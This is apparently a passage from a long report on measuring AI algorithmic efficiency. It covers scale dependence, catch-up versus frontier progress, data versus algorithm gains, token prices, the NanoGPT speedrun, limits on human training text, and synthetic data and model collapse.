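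Forethought adds that the finding could also support a faster forecast. Larger budgets may make inventions worthwhile that have no benefit at today's scale, and the pace of earlier discoveries is weak evidence of how many such inventions there are.

The extrapolation is the weak point. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. Epoch AI calls such an extrapolation heroic and points out that the dependence on scale could change with scale. In their own sensitivity test, the researchers widened or narrowed the gap between the exponents by a quarter while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might bring the two curves closer together.

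Other evidence on how much algorithmic progress depends on scale is mixed. Forethought cites two papers on the gain from mixture-of-experts designs. One puts it at about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at about 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. A constant factor of 2 would then understate this dependence. But Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its review although training compute grew little, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. Larger compute budgets very likely account for some of the measured progress, though how much is still a guess.

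### Catching up and moving ahead

A developer trying to match last year's best model has advantages that the model's creator lacked. The developer can use that model to generate training data, knows that the goal is reachable, and often has some idea how to reach it, because methods appear in papers or leak. A company at the frontier has no stronger public model to learn from, so the compute needed to reach an old level of performance can fall much faster than the frontier advances.

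One reason to expect the opposite is that if additional compute brings smaller and smaller improvements at the frontier, a better algorithm there replaces an enormous amount of compute. Aaron Scher, who did the analysis for MIRI, mentions this possibility but is unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks, as opposed to predicting text.

Scher argues that the usual figure of 3 times a year describes pre-training up to 2023 and doesn't fit the period since, when post-training also improved. He compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and did better on the tests. At his higher estimate of 57 times a year, this elevenfold saving should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap. But he chose the pair partly because both were among the most efficient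 models when they came out, so they can't show what is typical.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, raised the failed objection about Llama and Grok, but his other objections are harder to dismiss. He argued that the slopes for different score levels vary so widely that the method must be sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. He also argued that catching up with compute-intensive models such as Grok and Llama is easier than catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, so an average of the two rates isn't accurate for either group. But he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up.

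DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher then predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold saving. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold saving. Their forecasts were close, but Shah thought much of the saving wouldn't count as algorithmic progress, because later models fit the benchmarks better and do more of their computation when they answer.

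A fast catch-up rate matters to anyone worried about dangerous abilities spreading to small developers, but it doesn't measure progress at the frontier. If smaller companies matched GPT-5 with a twentieth of its compute, the frontier could meanwhile have advanced quickly or not at all.

Statistical methods can also mix leaders and followers. The 2024 scaling-law study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also spend the most on compute, the regression attributes some of their success to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If the laboratories that spend the least have the best algorithms, it overestimates progress. Epoch AI reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill in which the true rate could be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate.

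### Better data in the guise of better algorithms

Most of these methods calculate efficiency as the progress left over after subtracting the effect of compute. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for this remainder because most of it comes from better data. A comparison of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 in Epoch AI's review makes this plausible. The models appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

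Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a typical public model recipe and a typical public text dataset. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and data, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the model recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient.

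Again, the gains don't multiply. Multiplied together, they would give a factor of 44, but when Patel and Han changed both at once, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That annual rate is far below the usual estimate of 3 times. They give several reasons, including that small runs miss any gains that depend on scale and that their experiments left out synthetic data.

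The choice of benchmark also affected their result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, scored lower than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. The benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions about ordinary English prose, so the Pile's variety did little to raise scores. Filtering may also stop helping larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought mentions a paper in which filtering helps at small training budgets but does harm at large ones. The 12-fold gain from data therefore may not apply to frontier models.

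Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a different problem because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold only because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The saving is real for anyone who already has the larger model, but it doesn't help a company build a model stronger than any that exists.

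Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by dropping distilled models from their main analysis. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models probably remained. The results were similar when they kept all the models, which suggests that distillation wasn't the main reason for their sixfold rate. Scher objects to dropping distilled models when the question is about catching up, since developers who are behind do learn from the models ahead of them.

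Developers can also train models with particular benchmarks in mind, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data. Both raise scores more than they improve performance on real work. Epoch AI is only slightly less confident in fast progress as a result, because models do apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

### What the compute figures leave out

Most estimates of efficiency count only pre-training compute. Scher thought that post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in his data, but 80,000 Hours estimates that reinforcement learning has since become the larger part of training. If reinforcement learning uses half of a model's training compute, counting only pre-training makes the model look twice as efficient as it is.

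It is just as easy to underestimate progress. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and all the gains over 18 months came from post-training. Studies that track only how well a pre-trained model predicts text would have shown no progress at OpenAI in that time, even though reasoning models were the period's biggest advance.

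Models that reason at length also shift some of the computation from training to answering. The newer of the two Qwen models was eleven times cheaper to train, but it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the tests in the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. By Scher's rough estimates, running the tests cost $38 with the newer model, about eleven times the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

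Scher doesn't consider this a serious problem, because he cares most about catastrophic misuse and the cost of a single task is usually small. He cites a study in which models wrote working attacks on software for about $24 each. Shah replies that cost matters for the useful work that today's models can barely manage. Shah's reply seems stronger for predictions about the whole economy, since a firm that uses an agent all day pays for every answer.

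Secrecy makes all of these problems worse. Forecasters have no published estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the most recent data come largely from open-weight models, whose developers are often catching up with the frontier.

Missing models distorted the results even before 2026. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it probably used less compute, but Scher left it out because he had no reliable estimate. The line for that level therefore started at the huge amount of compute Grok 3 used and fell more steeply than it should have. Errors in the existing figures also tend to exaggerate progress, because his method picks the model with the lowest compute at each level, which is more likely to be one whose compute was underestimated. In early versions of the analysis, a couple of wrong entries raised the estimated rate to 200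 times a year.

### Which errors could imitate or hide an acceleration

An error can make progress appear to accelerate, or hide a real acceleration, only if the size of the error changes over time. For example, benchmark tuning that inflated every year's estimate by the same factor would do neither.

| Source of error | What would create a false acceleration | What would hide a real one |
|---|---|---|
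| Scale dependence | Compute starts to grow faster | Compute growth slows while researchers invent more |
| Catch-up | Followers get better access to strong models | Leaders speed up but keep their models and methods to themselves |
| Distillation | More developers train on a stronger model's output | Developers lose access to stronger models |
| Benchmark tuning | Developers aim more closely at the tests | Progress moves to skills that the tests don't cover |
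| Post-training and answering | Uncounted compute takes a larger share | Gains come from stages that the measure ignores |
| Secrecy | Underestimates of compute enter the data | The fastest-improving models have no compute estimates |

The exponent from the LSTM comparison can quantify the first row. If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.5. If compute growth rises to tenfold, the factor rises to 1.9, and efficiency seems to accelerate even without any new methods. If compute stops growing, the factor drops to 1. Developers can avoid this error by comparing each new method with the previous year's at the same compute budget, and repeating the comparison at several budgets. The companies that train the largest models are best placed to do this, but they seldom publish such results.

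The errors in the catch-up and secrecy rows are harder to correct, and they can occur together. Suppose a company uses a strong internal model to speed up its research and to train a small model for sale. If outsiders could estimate the small model's compute, they would see a sudden gain in efficiency that came partly from distillation. Their data would not show the faster research behind that gain, because the strong model has no public score or compute estimate.

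## Prices and public training contests as evidence of efficiency

Outsiders rarely learn how efficiently an AI company trains its models, though companies do announce individual gains. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important computation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened overall training time by 1%. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes this announcement and calls it quite plausible that companies make other discoveries without disclosing them. A handful of announcements isn't enough to calculate a yearly rate of improvement, so forecasters turn to two public sources of evidence: the prices companies charge for their models, and contests to train a small model as fast as possible.

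### The price of a fixed score

AI companies charge by the token, usually more for the text the model writes than for the text a customer sends. Epoch AI tracks the price of achieving a given benchmark score by fitting a line to successive record-low prices. MIRI used a similar method for catch-up efficiency, but with FLOP instead of dollars.

GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% for $0.12. The fall between those two prices is about 27 times a year, while a line fitted through all the record-low prices gives 40. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9 to 900 times a year, with a median of 50. When it excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rose to 200, which it interpreted as a recent acceleration.

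Later data make that acceleration doubtful. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on the benchmark, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. (Epoch AI had left out reasoning models for the same reason.) They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI. The price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimate was 4.7, but the interval was wide enough to include a rise in prices.

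Average price declines also hide a large difference between easy and hard tasks. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

### What a lower price contains

A model's price can fall even if the model stays the same. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 ten months later. Cheaper chips, better software for running the model or a thinner profit margin could each explain the cut, and none of them makes training more efficient. Improvements in running models for customers can be substantial. OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped raise the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%.

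Developers also replace large models with smaller ones that perform as well. In July 2023 the cheapest model that could match GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, which cost $0.56. In September 2024 it was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which cost $0.08 and scored higher. This comes closer to algorithmic efficiency, but a developer can also improve a small model by training it for longer or on a larger model's output, which lowers the price but increases the training compute.

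Changes in profit margins can raise or lower prices within days. According to the newsletter The Signal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model in August 2026 at $0.87 per million output tokens and within days raised the price to $1.98, or $3.96 at peak hours.

To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company with the chips can download and sell access to. Competition should keep their prices close to cost, so the gap between their trend and the overall trend gives a rough measure of shrinking margins. The researchers then divided by the improvement in hardware, taking the cost of a given amount of computing to fall by 30% a year. Their figures imply the following split:

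| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition and margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The remainder of about 3 happens to match the usual estimate for training, but it concerns the cost of running a model and still includes gains from better data and distillation. It also depends on which models are counted. The figures in the table come only from models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. With all open-weight models included, the price of a GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues think the other models were built for speed or for skills that the benchmark doesn't test. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold figure describes the models with the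 best scores for their price rather than the typical model.

### The price of a finished task

Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-setting model on the same three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If a unit of computation becomes ten times cheaper, but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as many units, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Among the efficient models, controlling for the price of the run cut the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond by about half, so some of the apparent technical progress came from spending more on each answer. On AIME, the same adjustment cut the improvement by only about 15%.

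List prices show a similar split. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the token prices of economy models halve about every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models show almost no trend. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp in which American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September. Part of that drop may reflect a move to weaker models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

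What a buyer wants to know is the cost of getting a job done. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this as

cost of a correct solution = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds

An agent that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $2 per solution. The lowest available cost fell exponentially over time on airline and retail customer-service tasks, for which the estimated cost of a human worker was $2.06, but only 16 such tasks were tested.

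More recent evidence doesn't settle whether the price per task is still falling. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, multiplied each model's posted price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and adjusted for quality. The resulting price rose by about a third a year from April 2025, but the interval for the annual change runs from a fall of roughly half to more than a doubling. Zhu had token counts only from July and August 2026 and applied them to every earlier month, so the series misses any change in how many tokens a given model used. The choice of period matters a good deal, since Gundlach and colleagues' data, which start in April 2024, show a clear fall at a fixed score, while Zhu's series, which starts a year later, doesn't establish whether the price rose or fell. The methods also differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that the trend reversed.

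Which model costs less also depends on the task. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, a basic run with GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task and one with the Chinese model GLM cost $0.055. The Signal describes a 246-task study by the company AlphaSense in which higher-priced American models cost less in total on complex work than lower-priced Chinese ones, because they needed fewer tokens and steps.

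Rising costs at the frontier would matter most if they made agents too expensive to replace human labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, finds no sign of this in its data. Among tasks that models complete, the ratio of AI cost to human cost doesn't rise with task length, and it stays well below one even at the 80% time horizon.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Prices reflect many causes because companies set them for commercial reasons. A training contest removes most of those causes by fixing everything except the method. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a held-out sample of web text falls to 3.28. The original design is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the design, the settings, the low-level code and the optimizer (the rule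 for adjusting parameters after each error). They publish the code for every record.

*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, April 2026) reports that 36 contributors to the NanoGPT training contest had set 77 records by March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A social media post collected on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page reports a further cut to 77.34 seconds in June.

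A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but the early contestants were mostly catching up with published research. METR's researcher, with help from Anthropic's Claude Code, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6, which multiply to roughly the total gain. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. From January 2025 to April 2026, after most of the catching up, training time fell by 57%, or about twofold a year. Two analyses cited by METR and starting from the original GPT-2 of 2019 find that the compute needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

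The note also grades records by how non-obvious their ideas were. Shallow and moderate contributions, such as switching to a newly released library, produced a factor of about 21, which leaves about 1.5 for the deeper ones. Agents shared credit with people for four records. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but they closely resembled recent human records. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts or how much computing they took.

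For a fairer comparison, METR ran six models on the contest in July, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. Interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by an AI model suggested that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The labour estimate is shaky because it leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas, but the agents' gains were small whatever the true figure is.

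Far larger budgets have also brought modest gains. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 agent runs on a related track, where contestants may change little besides the optimizer and the settings. The runs used about 14,000 chip-hours, and the best result was 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

### From a small contest to a large model

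The speedrun measures how much faster people can train one small model to one target on known hardware. This avoids guesses about secret compute budgets, and anyone can check a record using the published code. The text collection is fixed, so gains from better data can't be mistaken for gains from a better algorithm. But this also excludes data improvements, which Patel and Han found to be the larger part of progress in pre-training.

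The contest also measures time rather than operations. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a rough breakdown of three months of records, with 19 seconds saved by machine-learning ideas and 9 by engineering. Some of the engineering gains come from using the chips better, which makes training cheaper but wouldn't appear in an estimate based on FLOP.

The contest doesn't show whether a trick helps a frontier model. Gains that grow with scale are barely visible at 124 million parameters, and tricks tuned to a run of less than two minutes may do nothing in a run of several months. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and rejected some as brittle, including one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target loss. Many of the others adjusted settings, which he considered "less useful for helping out on other models". But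 some inventions do carry over. Muon, an optimizer first developed for the speedrun, was later used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

In its August survey, METR looked for an acceleration in seven public records of optimization, including the speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. None showed a clear change of pace in 2026, although reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. This is weak evidence against faster progress inside AI companies, because the public records could look the same if the companies kept their discoveries secret. A burst of new speedrun records would also be ambiguous, since it might mean only that someone had paid for thousands more agent runs. The cost of each 1% improvement would be more informative, because greater spending alone wouldn't explain a sharp drop in that cost. METR found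 that it stayed roughly constant while the speedrun record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

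## How synthetic data is made, and when it helps or harms a model

Larger training runs need more text as well as more computation, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when language models would use up the public supply. They revised the forecast in 2024, and enough time has passed to compare it with events.

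### The supply of human text

The researchers estimated how much text search engines can find by multiplication:

tokens on the indexed web = number of pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers' median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

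Much of this text is too low in quality to use. Villalobos and colleagues thought that, after removing duplicates, developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without making the model much worse. But developers can train on the good text several times, which is at best equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. After adjusting for quality and repetition, Epoch AI put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

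To forecast demand, the researchers used the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Since compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, and the rule makes N equal to D/20,

D = √(20 × C / 6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens. The final forecast combined this rule with the past growth of training sets, which was 2.4-fold a year. In the median case, models would use the whole stock in 2028, with a plausible range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This would bring the date forward by about a year.

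The few figures published since then fit the forecast. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and *It's All Training* (2026) lists about 36 trillion for Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, 2.4 times as many. At that pace, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. This is weak evidence, because the companies with the largest models mostly don't publish their token counts, and a reported total may include synthetic text.

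Elon Musk claimed in January 2025 that AI companies had run out of human data the year before (Fortune, 2025). That date would be far too early for the web as a whole, but it is more plausible for the best text in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open datasets. Common Crawl has about 130 trillion tokens, and Meta used about a tenth as many for Llama 3.

In its 2025 report, Epoch AI still expected human text to run out before 2030, but it no longer expected a data shortage. It estimated that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more. Villalobos and colleagues had judged the stock of images and video too small to prevent a bottleneck. The two estimates conflict partly because nobody knows how many words of text an hour of video is worth as training data.

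Synthetic data is the other option, and models can easily produce enough of it. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Whether a model learns anything useful from such text depends on how developers make it.

### Four ways to make training text

Rephrasing stays closest to human writing. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite pages from Common Crawl. They used one prompt to get clear, well-organized prose in the style of Wikipedia and another to get a question-and-answer conversation. The facts still come from the original page, so the model mainly supplies better wording. *It's All Training* cites earlier work in which models retained more from rewritten pages than from repeated copies of the originals.

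For textbook-style data, the model also generates the content. Kang and colleagues drew keywords at random from Common Crawl and asked the same Mistral model to write chapters on them, with definitions, worked examples and often exercises. Microsoft popularized this approach with its Phi models. Phi-1.5, with only 1.3 billion parameters, matched the scores of much larger models after training mostly on synthetic textbooks. Later Phi models again included selected web pages. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged that textbook data gives a model less factual grounding and can make it hallucinate more often.

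Developers can also put questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on its answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on solutions written by R1, its reasoning model, and they learned to reason at length without any reinforcement learning of their own. This kind of distillation also passes on the stronger model's mistakes unless someone removes them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained this way are prone to making things up and often lack rare knowledge.

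R1 itself learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method that doesn't need a stronger model. The model tries each problem many times, and a program checks its solutions. The developer can also use the accepted solutions as training text.

Developers can get data that is better than a model's usual output by checking its answers and keeping only the correct ones. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one correct solution, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. With a reliable checker, every solution the developer keeps is correct, even though most attempts are wrong. If the model never solves the problem, however, the developer has nothing to keep. Epoch AI mentions this limit too. A model mostly writes the kind of thing it has already learned to write, and important abilities may lie outside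 that range.

The method needs little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek began R1's reasoning training with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens from them, on the order of 100,000 times as many. In subjects without a reliable way to check answers, developers can use another language model as the judge, but Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether synthetic data would work as well in those subjects.

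### Model collapse

Synthetic data can harm models when developers train each new model on the previous one's output. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting loss of quality and variety "model collapse". According to Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), models first lose rare patterns while their average performance looks stable. Over later generations, the thesis says, their output becomes more uniform and less accurate, and in extreme cases it turns into nonsense.

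Rare things disappear first because a model's output can leave them out by chance. For example, a word might appear once in a large corpus. If a model that reproduces the frequency of every word exactly generates a new corpus of the same length, the word has about a 37% chance of being missing from it. If it is missing, the next model trained on that corpus will give it a probability of zero, so the word can never come back.

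*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that models forget common words more slowly than rare ones, with the number of generations before a word is lost rising roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original text. For a bell curve fitted to n samples in each generation, the spread shrinks to zero after about n generations, so with a million samples it would take about a million generations. In these simple cases, chance alone therefore causes collapse slowly.

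Language models lose rare material faster because developers usually set them to ignore the least likely words when generating text. This keeps the output sensible but removes unusual content. In *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) work out how this affects a mixture of real and synthetic data. They rank pieces of knowledge from common to rare and assume that the frequency of the i-th piece is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The synthetic data contains only the first k pieces, in the same proportions.

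If a share π of the training data is real, learning goes through three phases. The model learns common knowledge quickly until it has seen about k^β examples. It then improves very little until about k^β/π examples, when it has seen enough real data to learn rare knowledge too and starts improving again. With 10% real data, the plateau lasts until the training set is ten times as large as when the plateau began. Wang and colleagues observed this pattern in an image-classification task where they knew how rare each category was. The plateau can therefore be mistaken for evidence that more data no longer helps.

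### Keeping the real data

In the early experiments, each generation's synthetic data replaced all the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unrealistic, since the original human text remains available after models generate more. The researchers compared this with adding each new batch to all the old data. Replacing the data led towards collapse, while accumulating it avoided collapse in models of different sizes and designs.

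The mathematics is simple for linear models that train on equally large batches. Let e be the squared error after training on the real data alone. With replacement, every generation adds an equal new error, so after n generations the total is n × e, which grows without limit. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data in generation i. It shifts the model by 1/i as much, and therefore adds 1/i² as much squared error:

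total error = e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < e × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × e

However many generations of models are trained, the error stays less than π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error with real data alone. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider class of models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) concludes that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two papers use "collapse" for different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error doesn't grow without limit from one generation to the next. Dohmatob and colleagues found that the error levels off above zero as the training set grows.

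Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, derive where the floor comes from. Suppose that real data follow the line y = 2x, while a flawed model produces synthetic examples along y = 1.8x. If a share p of a shuffled training set is synthetic, the new model settles on a slope of 2 − 0.2p. With p = 0.1 the slope is 1.98, and no amount of additional data in the same proportions will bring it to 2. In general,

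error floor ∝ p² × (mismatch between synthetic and real data)²

Because the error floor scales with the square of the synthetic share, a small share is much less harmful than the word "collapse" suggests. At a share of 10%, the floor is 1% of the error that synthetic data alone would leave, and at a share of 1% it is 0.01%. In this simple model, a little synthetic data can stop improvement in principle, but the effect would be too small to notice in practice. Dohmatob and colleagues reported harm from a 1% share in an experiment with GPT-2, but Kang and colleagues point out that this model had only 124 million parameters and was trained on simple stories.

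Both theoretical papers find that bad synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones. This would be a problem for frontier companies, although the theory covers linear regression and only approximates language models.

The order of training also matters. Li and Zou show that the floor disappears if the model learns from synthetic data first and real data afterwards. In the example, the synthetic stage would bring the slope to 1.8 and the real stage would then move it towards 2. This requires less real data than training on real data alone, provided that 1.8 is closer to the truth than the starting point was. Companies often do the opposite and add synthetic reasoning data after ordinary web text. By the same logic, this makes sense only if the synthetic data is closer than the web text to what the developer wants the model to do, as correct solutions to hard problems may be.

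Checking helps because it reduces the mismatch. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows that selecting good synthetic examples can prevent collapse, and analyses when selection works. This is one of the most hopeful results in the field, and three of the paper's researchers also worked on *Strong Model Collapse*, which contains the most pessimistic one.

But keeping old data doesn't protect every skill. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after training on accumulated synthetic data. The researchers used a method from educational testing to estimate which skills the model had mastered on school mathematics problems. Already strong skills improved while weak ones got worse, so the average score could stay the same or even rise despite the losses.

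### Rephrased text against textbooks

Most research on model collapse uses small models or simple equations, but Kang and colleagues tested synthetic data under conditions closer to real pre-training. They trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, which took over 100,000 hours of chip time. They started with a baseline of unfiltered text from Common Crawl and replaced a third, two-thirds or all of it with rephrased or textbook-style text. They then measured how well the models predicted English text from Wikipedia and 14 other sources.

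For each mixture, they fitted the data part of the scaling law, L = B/D^β + E, to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and used it to predict the loss at 200 billion. The average error was 0.41%.

| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No faster; projected to be worse for larger models |
| 2/3 rephrased, 1/3 web | Much better; about as good as the mixture below |
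| 1/3 rephrased, 2/3 web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large training sets |
| All textbook | Clearly worse |
| 2/3 textbook, 1/3 web | Worse |
| 1/3 textbook, 2/3 web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The researchers used about 400 further training runs to estimate the best share of synthetic data more precisely. For rewritten prose, it was around 30% at every scale. For text in question-and-answer form, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbook data, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate, because the researchers tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, apart from the 33% mixtures in the main experiment.

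Using a larger model to rephrase text didn't always produce better training data. Text rephrased by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion. But a model with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model, and it did worse on rewritten prose.

These results count against the strongest claims about collapse. The projected value of E, the loss that more data and larger models can't remove, was lower with every mixture than with web text alone, whereas the theory predicts that synthetic data should raise it. One likely reason is that the theory assumes real data is a perfect sample of what the model should learn. Raw web pages are far from perfect, so a cleaner rewrite can help even if it loses some variety. The researchers couldn't confirm a simple version of this explanation, though, because the frequencies of individual words in the raw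 web text were closer to those in the test material than the frequencies in the synthetic text were.

The problem with textbook data in Kang and colleagues' results seems better described as missing variety than as model collapse, the pattern they say the results follow. The higher loss does fit that pattern. But in strong model collapse, the floor on loss should matter most with very large training sets, whereas textbook data did the most harm in small runs, and a one-third share of it became helpful in larger ones.

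The speed-up of 5 to 10 times is probably too high for a company that already filters its data, because the baseline was unfiltered. The experiment also covers only one generation of training, so it can't show what happens when the model generating the data was itself trained on synthetic data. The benefits shrank as the models grew, at least with a fixed training set of 50 billion tokens. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, so applying the results to frontier models requires extrapolation.

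### Training on synthetic text alone

In September 2026 the French company PleIAs and several universities trained models entirely on synthetic text. *It's All Training* describes their dataset, SYNTH. The SYNTH models need no separate post-training, because the training text already consists of questions, reasoning and answers.

The researchers began with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most from a list that its editors consider vital, and divided them into short passages. Using examples from a frontier model, they trained two helper models. The first turned each passage into about 100 questions. Prompting one large model for questions produced repetitive wording, so the researchers chose the type of question, difficulty, user, language, style and expected result at random. The second helper received the question, its passage and a related passage, and wrote out the reasoning and the answer.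 In one case out of five, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. Together with some additional tasks, such as arithmetic and editing, this process turned about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of training data.

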